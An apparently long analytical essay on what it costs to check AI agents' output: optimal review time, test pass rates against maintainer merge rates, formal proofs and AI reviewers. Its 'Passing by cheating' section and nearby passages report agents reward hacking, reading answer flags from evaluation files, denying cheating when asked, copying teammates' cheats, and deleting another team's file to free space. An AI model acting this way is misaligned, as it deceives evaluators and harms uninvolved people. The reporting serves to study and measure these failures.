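Lijo works out how long a sensible reviewer would spend. Suppose a draft has a chance q of containing a serious defect. The reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is a defect, finding it takes k minutes on average, and the chance of finding it follows a curve that the mathematician Bernard Koopman used in the 1940s to plan naval searches:

```
chance of finding a defect that is there = 1 − e^(−V/k)
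```

The first minutes of checking find the most, and each later minute finds less. A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. The expected total, in minutes, is therefore

```
V + q × R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + q × c × e^(−V/k)
```

One more minute of checking is worth its cost as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

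```
V* = k × ln(q/q*),   where   q* = k/(c − R)
```

If q is below the threshold q*, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a defect takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it isn't caught. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Chance that a draft is defective | Best checking time | Defects that escape |
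| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

As the model improves from 50% defective drafts to 1%, the reviewer saves almost 20 minutes per draft, but the quality of the finished work doesn't change. The reviewer stops checking once the chance that the draft has an undiscovered defect falls to q*, which depends only on the costs. Better drafts start closer to q*, so they need less checking. Quality improves only once the model is so reliable that the reviewer doesn't check drafts at all.

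Quality does improve while people are still checking if outputs become easier to check or the stakes rise. If finding a defect takes two and a half minutes instead of five, the share that escapes falls by half, and the best checking time for a model that errs 10% of the time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. If an escaped defect loses 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and the best checking time for the same drafts rises from 12.3 minutes to 24.

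Buyers don't know q, which makes the threshold less useful. They have to estimate it from thoroughly checked drafts, not from the model's score on a benchmark of other tasks. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a buyer needs 352 consecutive checked drafts of the same kind of work with no defects. Checking that many is a large expense for a small firm, and a buyer may have to repeat it when the model or the work changes.

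The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic rule failed and the escape rate changed as the AI model improved. If the reviewer stops at the first defect found, escapes rise from 0.60% of drafts to 0.84% as the AI model's error rate falls from 30% to 2%. The calculation also allows only one serious defect per draft and no false alarms.

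Lijo tested parts of the theory on an AI reviewer of a short brief containing nine financial figures. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, as the theory predicts, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. It switched from none to all near the error rate at which a full check would save as much time as it took. No errors escaped a full check, so the experiment couldn't show whether escapes level off at q*. It also doesn't show how people behave.

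### When the checker doesn't bear the whole loss

Lijo's reviewer counts every minute of harm, including harm to other people, but an employee may not. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* therefore separates the worker's interests from the employer's. The worker can do the job by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's payoff changes linearly with how much work goes to the AI, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in ability or technology can cause a sudden switch.

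In this model, a better AI can make the finished work worse. In the paper's standard settings, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If a worker can't spot the AI's errors and doing the job takes 1 unit of effort, handing it over unchecked would save that unit but lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units in expected success, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 units, the worker delegates, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The employer then loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 units and gets back only 0.3, its share of the effort saved.

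Lijo's theory predicts that quality stays level as the AI improves if the reviewer bears the full cost. In the model here, quality can fall because the worker counts little more than half of what a failure costs the employer. Workers who are good at spotting errors do better with AI in both models.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* also shows how to estimate the quantities in its model from real records, using data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician matched the expert labels on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8%. With help, the clinician took about a third less time. In the paper's model, checking the AI took 62% as long as reading the X-ray unaided and caught 9% of the AI's errors. But this clinician read only 38 cases, so the 9% reflects a difference of one case between the AI alone and the AI with the clinician.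 The paper presents the calculation as an illustration of its method.

### How well people spot an agent's errors

Three small user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) give better evidence on detection. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows the user a trace (a running record of its plan, actions and screenshots). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

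In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Together, they and the agent got one of nine completed attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten when listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and ten of twelve when calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

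The second study tested whether a better summary of the agent's work would help. Participants judged finished answers using three designs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with linked evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

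People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Others were reassured by the evidence shown, even when it didn't settle the question. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible plan but hid mistakes in carrying it out.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace and compared it with the ordinary display. Participants judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, and the slight gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display, compared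 with 271 with the ordinary one. But among those who accepted a wrong answer, the new display raised average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Participants caught only 54% of errors, but they were doing quick checks of unfamiliar web research with nothing at stake. An accountant with two hours and a professional reputation to protect should do better. However, participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. Everyday checking may therefore catch fewer errors.

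Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as correct. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was enough. A reviewer who has to work out what the task required is doing part of the work as well as checking the result.

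### Adding the check to the running example

The running example has a $3 attempt that is sound half the time and a $20 human check that catches 90% of bad work. Out of 100 attempts, the buyer accepts all 50 sound ones and 5 of the 50 bad ones, so

```
cost per accepted job = ($3 + $20)/0.55 = $42
bad share of accepted jobs = 5/55 = 9%
```

The price per success was $6 before checking. Adding the check raises it to $42, which is 42% of what the human charges, and about $36 of that pays for checking. Cutting the price of an attempt tenfold would save less than $5. If 90% of attempts were sound, an accepted job would cost about $25, and with a perfect agent it would still cost $23.

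A worse check makes the agent look cheaper. If the reviewer caught only 54% of bad work, as in the third user study, the buyer would accept 73 of every 100 attempts and the cost per accepted job would fall to $32, but 31% of the accepted jobs would be bad.

Imperfect checks also make retrying riskier. Take the earlier workload in which the agent always succeeds on half the jobs and never on the rest. The buyer again allows up to five attempts before paying the human $100, but now has to check each one. On a job the agent can't do, each further attempt makes the buyer more likely to accept bad work, and the probability reaches 41% after five attempts. The average cost is $88 a job, and a fifth of all finished jobs are bad. If the buyer hands the job to the human after one rejected attempt, the average cost is $68 and only 5% are bad. Retrying was nearly free when the buyer could recognize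 failures at no cost. Here each retry costs $23 and may lead the buyer to accept bad work, which costs $500 that the earlier $42 doesn't yet include.

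## Automatic checks: when a passed test can stand for finished work

In software, a program can often do the kind of checking that costs $86 a task in GDPval. Programmers write tests, which run code and compare the results with the expected ones, and rerunning a test costs almost nothing. Published success rates for coding agents usually come from such tests. Dividing the cost of an attempt by one of these rates gives the cost of a passed test, which equals the cost of usable work only if all the work that passes is usable.

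### An automatic check in the running example

Suppose the buyer in the running example replaces the $20 human check with an automatic one. It costs $1, catches 70% of bad work and never rejects good work. Out of 100 attempts, all 50 sound ones pass, and so do 15 of the 50 bad ones:

```
cost per accepted job = ($3 + $1)/0.65 = $6
bad share of accepted jobs = 15/65 = 23%
```

The cost was also $6 before the buyer paid for any checking. It stayed the same because the 15 bad jobs count as accepted work and spread the bill over more results. The buyer pays $400/50 = $8 per sound job but can't tell which jobs are sound. An agent whose work is sound half the time would have a reported success rate of 65% on a benchmark with this grader.

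The bad share depends on the agent as well as the check. If p is the share of attempts that are sound and d is the share of bad work that the check catches, then

```
bad share of accepted jobs = (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))
```

Suppose a test catches 70% of wrong results and passes every correct one. If the agent is right 90% of the time, about 3% of the work that passes is wrong. If it is right 10% of the time, about 73% is wrong. Since success rates fall as tasks get longer, tests that are good enough for an agent's short jobs may be nearly useless for its long ones.

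Retrying makes this worse, as it does with the human check. On a job the agent can't do, each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, so a bad result will pass within five attempts 83% of the time. In the earlier example workload, the agent always succeeds on half the jobs and never on the rest. If it gets up to five attempts before a human takes over, the buyer pays about $16 a job with the automatic check, compared with $88 with the human check, but 42% of the jobs finished under the automatic check are bad.

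### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The best evidence on how much bad work passes automatic checks comes from open-source software, where volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from such projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests don't measure whether the patch is readable or follows the project's conventions.

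METR first compared the two standards on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects without seeing the maintainers' own tests, and passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked.

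METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. These averages imply about 48 minutes of repair for a patch that had failed. The maintainers had taken about 78 minutes to do the tasks themselves, so a passing patch saved about 52 minutes and a failing one saved about 30. Cost per success leaves out both the repair that a passing patch still needs and the time that a failing patch saves. At the $143.61 an hour that METR used elsewhere, 26 minutes of repair costs $62, a third of the cost of having a maintainer do the whole task.

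These repair times are rough guesses. The reviewers weren't the maintainers, and they could refer to the finished human version, which a buyer wouldn't have. Both projects also have stricter code standards than many commercial projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 of the benchmark's problems. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

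On average across the models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would merge. METR then divided the merge rate by 68%, because maintainers also rejected some work that had previously been accepted. This adjustment reduced the gap to 24 points, but about half of the patches that passed the tests were still unacceptable.

The adjusted figure makes the comparison with people fairer, but still not equal. Most human patches go through rounds of comments and revision before a project merges them, while each agent had one try. A human's first draft might well score below 68%. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic tools, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

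Maintainers rejected some patches over style, but pickiness doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were about half the grader's. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so no single correction factor would fix a benchmark score.

The five models made about 475 attempts, and 265 passed the tests. If half of the passing patches were acceptable, the tests caught roughly 60% of all unacceptable patches, a little less than the 70% in the running example.

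If half of the passing patches are unacceptable, the cost per success doubles, which alone would still leave the agent looking very cheap. The effect on longer tasks is much larger. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Under the constant-hazard rule, an agent whose attempts cost 3% of the human price breaks even at about five times its horizon, so its break-even task length would fall from about four hours to 40 minutes. METR warns that these horizons are shaky because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

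Cost per success can fall while the amount of usable work hardly changes, if success means passing the tests. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than merge rates in general, but the trend largely disappeared when it included only models that were the best when released.

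Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Newer agents probably do better, but a buyer can't assume so from higher test scores, because those scores may not show whether the work would pass review.

Tests can also reject valid solutions, which makes an agent look more expensive than it is. OpenAI points out that this can happen because programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change. The problem seems to be small in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers who looked at failed patches found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems, and Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that OpenAI nevertheless argued in February 2026 that the benchmark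 no longer measures progress at the frontier, partly because of contamination, meaning that models may have been trained on the problems or their solutions.

### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. This makes the agent look cheaper. Suppose the agent in the running example cheats on half the jobs it would otherwise fail, and the test accepts the results. Its pass rate rises from 50% to 75% and its cost per success falls from $6 to $4, though it completes no more jobs correctly than before.

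*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how common this can be on a cybersecurity benchmark. The study tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. An agent passes by producing a secret string called a flag, which it is supposed to get by solving the problem. Some models instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation system's files.

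With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Calculating cost per success from the pass rate instead of the honest rate therefore understates the cost of an honest solution by a factor of 1.6. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), reports that GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two of them honestly, so its real cost per success was five times the apparent one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tasks, 19, and solved eight of them honestly.

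The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, cut the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction against cheating increased it. Similar earlier audits had reported far lower rates, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. Part of the difference must come from which models and tasks each audit covered, but a low rate may also mean that nobody checked closely. Cost per success also leaves out the cost of checking closely.

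Some of this wouldn't matter to an employer, because a programmer who finds and uses a published fix has usually done the job. But finding answers this way distorts forecasts, because the agent won't find one for a new problem. In its 2025 study, METR therefore excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best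 and worst models is far too large to be noise.

If these were the shares of passed results that are really cheats, an apparent cost of $6 per success would become $6.05 per honest success for GPT-6.2 Astra and $12.22 for Grok 4.7. Both are still far below the human's $100. It matters more that under 1% of the work the buyer accepts would be bad with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about half with Grok 4.7.

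Gray Swan's rates are harder to convert into false passes, however. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This may well have freed the space, but it harmed a team that had nothing to do with the job, and no test of the job itself would have detected that harm.

Cheating can also affect the data behind the usual cost comparisons. According to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

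Cheating can also spread when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A buyer who runs many agents on shared work therefore can't apply a cheating rate measured on single agents to the group.

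### Work that a machine can check

Automatic checking is close to perfect for some work. The clearest example is mathematics written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program in which every definition and proof step is code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind. The theorem, known as the classification of finite simple groups, lists the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that wrote the proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's agents had earlier taken 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as the company reported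 in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

The kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to read its 43 million lines to know that it is valid. When an agent's attempt at a step fails, the kernel rejects it and only the computing is lost, which is the assumption behind cost per success. Proofs also divide naturally into pieces, and the checks that make it worthwhile to split a long job cost almost nothing here.

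韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that an AI system from a team led by Tsinghua University formalized four theorems from the same classification in about seven months. One of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalize.

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. This can be substantial work. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) set out to state the classification in Lean without proving it, which required formal definitions of the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones that fit no general family. To leave out the proofs, van Doorn added an axiom that supplies a proof of any proposition. With that axiom, Lean would accept false theorems, so a reader has to check the axioms as well.

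The reading takes longer when the statement and its definitions are longer, but the length of the proof hardly affects it. In GDPval, by contrast, a review takes over a quarter as long as the task. The Tsinghua-led team faced a harder version of the problem because its system starts from the original books and papers. One of the team's four main technical difficulties was telling whether the formal version was faithful to the source, and the system stops and hands doubtful cases to people.

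Human checking of the original mathematics wasn't perfect either. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems and had to prove the theorem another way. They also list 31 human contributors. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, that would be 744 days of skilled labor, not counting the work of preparing the plan the agents started from. A cost per success for the project would therefore account for checking correctly but still omit some expensive human labor.

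Measured optimization comes close to this ideal, since anyone can run a program and time it. But a change can save time and still be unacceptable. The NanoGPT maintainer rejected some of the agents' time-saving ideas.

### AI models as reviewers

Most work can't be checked by a kernel or a stopwatch, so the obvious way to save on human review is to have a second model do it. If a model could review a GDPval deliverable as well as the expert for the 76 cents that GPT-5 needed to produce one, an acceptable result would cost about $4, compared with about $222 when the expert reviews every draft. Even if the review cost ten times as much, savings could exceed the roughly fourfold limit that expert review puts on them. Whether a model can replace the expert reviewer therefore probably depends on which errors it catches rather than on its price.

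Developers already rely on models to monitor other models. AISI used one to detect cheating in its own evaluations, giving it the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cheats that people had identified by hand. They still treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. Monitoring of this kind may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening.

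Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the $1 check in the running example is a model's review. The buyer sends whatever passes to a second model, which also costs $1 and catches 70% of bad work when it reviews alone. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it catches 70% of the bad work the first model missed. If both models misread the instructions in the same way, it may catch nothing more. The table also shows what happens when the human reviews only the work that passes the first check.

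| Checks | Cost per accepted job | Bad share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One $1 check | $6 | 23% |
| Two $1 checks with unrelated errors | $9 | 8% |
| Two $1 checks that miss the same errors | $7 | 23% |
| Human check alone | $42 | 9% |
| One $1 check, then the human, with unrelated errors | $33 | 3% |
| One $1 check, then the human, who misses nothing that the first check catches | $31 | 9% |

Two cheap reviewers with unrelated errors would do slightly better than the human at about a fifth of the cost, but if they shared all their errors, the second dollar would be wasted. Real pairs presumably share some of their errors, and the overlap is probably closer to total when both models learned from much the same data or when a model reviews its own work. A buyer can measure the overlap only by having a person check a sample of what both models accepted.

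Even a reviewer that catches a cheat may not stop the cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Each of those attempts needs another review and might get through.

The case for running an automatic check before a human one is stronger, because tests and people seem to catch different problems. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for faults that the tests weren't designed to find. In the running example, using both checks costs less than the human check alone, even if it catches no more errors, because the human reviews only 65 of 100 results. Those 65 reviews still make up about three quarters of the total cost.

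## Errors that pass the check: evidence from defect-cost accounting

Cost-of-quality accounting sorts the costs of bad work into four groups. Prevention is the cost of stopping defects from arising, such as spending on training and clear specifications. Appraisal is the cost of inspecting and testing. Internal failure is the cost of defects that the company finds before delivery, including scrapped work and repairs. External failure is the cost of defects that customers find.

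The table applies these groups to the running example, with an escaped defect now costing $500. Amounts are per accepted job, except in the cost-per-success column.

| Cost | In agent work | Cost per success | With the human check | With the automatic check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | The attempt that the buyer accepts | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Prevention | Specifying the job, supplying context | – | Not yet added | Not yet added |
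| Appraisal | Reviews and tests | – | $36.36 | $1.54 |
| Internal failure | Rejected attempts, repairs before delivery | $3.00 | $2.45 | $1.62 |
| External failure | Escaped defects | – | $45.45 | $115.38 |
| Total | | $6 | $87 | $122 |

Of the four groups of defect costs, cost per success includes only part of one, internal failure. It includes the $3 attempt that fails for each one that succeeds, but leaves out the cost of repairing a draft or handing a job back to a human.

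The totals come from adding expected losses to the earlier formula. If an attempt costs c and a check costs v, a share p of attempts is sound, the check catches a share d of bad work, and an escaped defect costs L, then

```
cost per accepted job, with escapes = (c + v + (1 − p)(1 − d) × L) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))
```

Replacing the human check with the automatic one cuts the cost from $42 to $6 if escaped defects are left out, but raises it from $87 to $122 if their cost is included. The $122 is more than the human charges for the whole job. The automatic check costs less than the human one only if an escaped defect costs less than $255. Running the automatic check first and sending what passes to the human costs $48 if the two make unrelated errors, and $76 if the automatic check catches nothing that the human would miss.

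Reliability now matters much more than the price of an attempt.

| Share of attempts that are sound | No check | Automatic check | Human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $253 | $122 | $87 |
| 90% | $53 | $20 | $31 |
| 99% | $8 | $6 | $24 |

With the human check, free attempts would save the buyer about $5 per accepted job, while an agent that is right 90% of the time would save $56. The more accurate agent would also make the automatic check cheaper than the human one. Retries look worse than before. On the earlier workload, where half the jobs always fail, allowing five human-checked attempts costs $190 a job, compared with $93 for allowing one.

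The comparison so far assumes that the human's work is flawless, which favors the human. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) cites a 1987 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers built 27 spreadsheets and felt confident that they were accurate, but 44% contained nontrivial defects. If one human job in 20 contained an uncaught defect that cost $500, the human would cost $125 per job, slightly more than the agent with the automatic check.

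### Does a defect cost more the later somebody finds it?

The $500 is invented, so it matters whether real escapes cost that much. According to a well-known rule in software engineering, a defect costs more to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. The reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that match the mistake.

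Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix later in a project. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* plotted the cost of a fix against the stage of the project, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery for large projects, and much less for small ones.

Boehm and Basili's 2001 list begins with the rule that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as doing so during requirements and design. They had added "often" since an earlier version because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and good design could reduce the ratio even for large ones. They also estimated that projects spend 40–50% of their effort on avoidable rework, meaning repairs that earlier discovery would have made cheaper or unnecessary. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell,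 2001) quotes a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that put the cost of correcting a requirements defect in the field at 50 to 200 times the cost of correcting it early.

TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported beliefs in software engineering, as saying that the evidence for Boehm's curve doesn't meet any reasonable standard of research.

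Bossavit's more detailed complaint concerns the relative defect costs in Roger Pressman's textbook, first published in 1982: 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, written as Morendil (2016), Bossavit traces these numbers to 1981 course notes by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to Bossavit's *Rubric*, an entry on the institute's history, it was a training program and had dropped that name before 1982. Later writers still cited the numbers as IBM research, and a 2014 conference paper credited a ratio of 200 to 1 to researchers at the institute in 2009.

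A reader who had worked at the British computer maker ICL objected that reports from the period, including IBM's, had shown similar increases. Bossavit asked to see the reports. The original ratios may have been roughly right for projects of the time, but a buyer in 2026 can't learn much from numbers that nobody can check.

### A test on 171 projects

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in newer data. They found only nine earlier sources based on real projects, and most of those had no raw data still available. They then analyzed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged the phase in which each defect entered, the phase in which they removed it, and how long they worked on it.

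These are the median times to resolve a defect, in minutes:

| Where the defect entered | At the first review | In unit testing | In integration testing | In system testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests cover one piece of a program, integration tests cover the pieces together, and system tests cover the whole. No increase in fix time came close to a hundredfold. The only statistically distinct increase was for errors made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the first review. The time within which 90% of fixes were finished also rose far less than a hundredfold. For requirements errors, it went from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 minutes in system testing.

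The method should, if anything, have overstated the time needed to remove defects late. Menzies and colleagues divided all the time spent in a review or test by the number of defects removed there, so a long test that found few defects produced a high time per defect. But the times vary a great deal, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. For these projects, the data are much stronger evidence against the huge ratios than against a doubling or tripling for requirements errors.

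The projects were also unusual. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, early reviews and careful logging. The employer of two of the paper's four authors had developed it. Such teams may avoid expensive late fixes because they take the old rule seriously.

The most important gap for estimating the cost of escaped defects is that the data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the classic curves had already risen steeply by then, so a flat line before delivery is evidence against those curves. That is a fair argument about programmers' repair time, but it is little help in estimating the other costs of an escaped defect, such as lost sales, support calls or a decision based on a wrong figure, because these begin only when somebody uses the work.

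The rule holds only in a fairly modest form. Late fixes can be very expensive in large or badly structured systems, but no single multiplier applies everywhere. For someone delegating to an agent, it may matter little whether a check catches a mistake early or late in testing, as long as this happens before anyone relies on the result. In the running example, an escaped error costs $500, about 12 times the $42 it costs to replace a rejected result. That ratio lies between Boehm and Basili's 5 and 100, but a buyer can't tell from their ratios whether 12 is right for a particular job.

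### How much quality is worth paying for

Accountants disagree about whether more checking is always better, even when escapes are expensive. Sisto, summarizing research on the cost-of-quality model, describes one camp that looks for the level of quality at which total cost is lowest, and another that aims for zero defects and sees little value in the trade-off. Slaughter, Harter and Krishnan (1998), in *Evaluating the cost of software quality*, side with the first camp. They treat quality improvement as an investment, warn that companies can spend too much on it, and want managers to justify each effort by comparing spending on quality with the cost of failures.

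Boehm and Basili give figures for such a comparison. In a cost model fitted to 161 projects, highly dependable software cost 53% more per instruction to write than software with low dependability. The return comes later. Maintaining the low-dependability version costs about 50% more per instruction than writing it did, while maintaining the dependable version costs about 15% less. If maintenance accounts for 70% of the lifetime bill, the two come out almost level:

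```
low dependability:   1.00 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1.50) = 1.35
high dependability:  1.53 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 1.37
```

The extra care therefore roughly pays for itself even before counting harm to users. For something like a commercial billing system, where defects in use cost as much as building and maintaining the software, Boehm and Basili estimate that owning the low-dependability version costs about three times as much. Spending the extra 53% on a script that will be run only once brings little benefit. The same should hold for agents' work, so a cheap automatic check may suit a disposable job but not software that will last ten years.

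NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) estimated that the United States would save $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of GDP, if developers found every bug at the stage where they introduced it. In a more realistic scenario, with better but imperfect tools, the saving was $22.2 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of all the harm that software bugs do.

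The research institute RTI, which did the work for NIST, interviewed 10 developers and 179 users of design software in the car and aerospace industries, and 4 developers and 98 users in financial services. It then calculated a cost per employee and extended that to the rest of manufacturing and services. The national figure thus depends on 14 software developers and on the assumption that other industries resemble these two, which differed from each other. Users bore most of the cost in the car and aerospace industries, while developers bore most of it in financial services. In the national total, users bear about 60%. The estimate is useful as evidence that escaped defects cost money, but much less useful for estimating the cost of any one defect.

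### Does AI-assisted work contain more errors?

People working alone make errors too, so a fair comparison should count only the extra errors that come with using AI. METR's maintainers found that agents' patches that pass the tests are less likely to be acceptable than human patches that a project has already merged.

METR's randomized trial of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 also recorded how long they spent fixing their code after review. Lijo reanalyzed the 230 tasks with such records. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on these fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't. The difference of about five minutes could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 12 minutes. These fixes also address problems that reviewers caught, which are internal failures.

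To measure escapes, someone has to audit finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it. Lijo proposes that such a study report both the time saved and the difference between the groups in the share of finished work that contains a defect.

The difference can be negative. In one experiment that Lijo tabulates, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better. In another, people writing with AI help took 40% less time and earned better grades. The price of an error matters to the decision when AI saves time but adds errors, not when it makes work both faster and better.

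### The break-even defect cost

For those cases Lijo defines the break-even defect cost:

```
break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task
```

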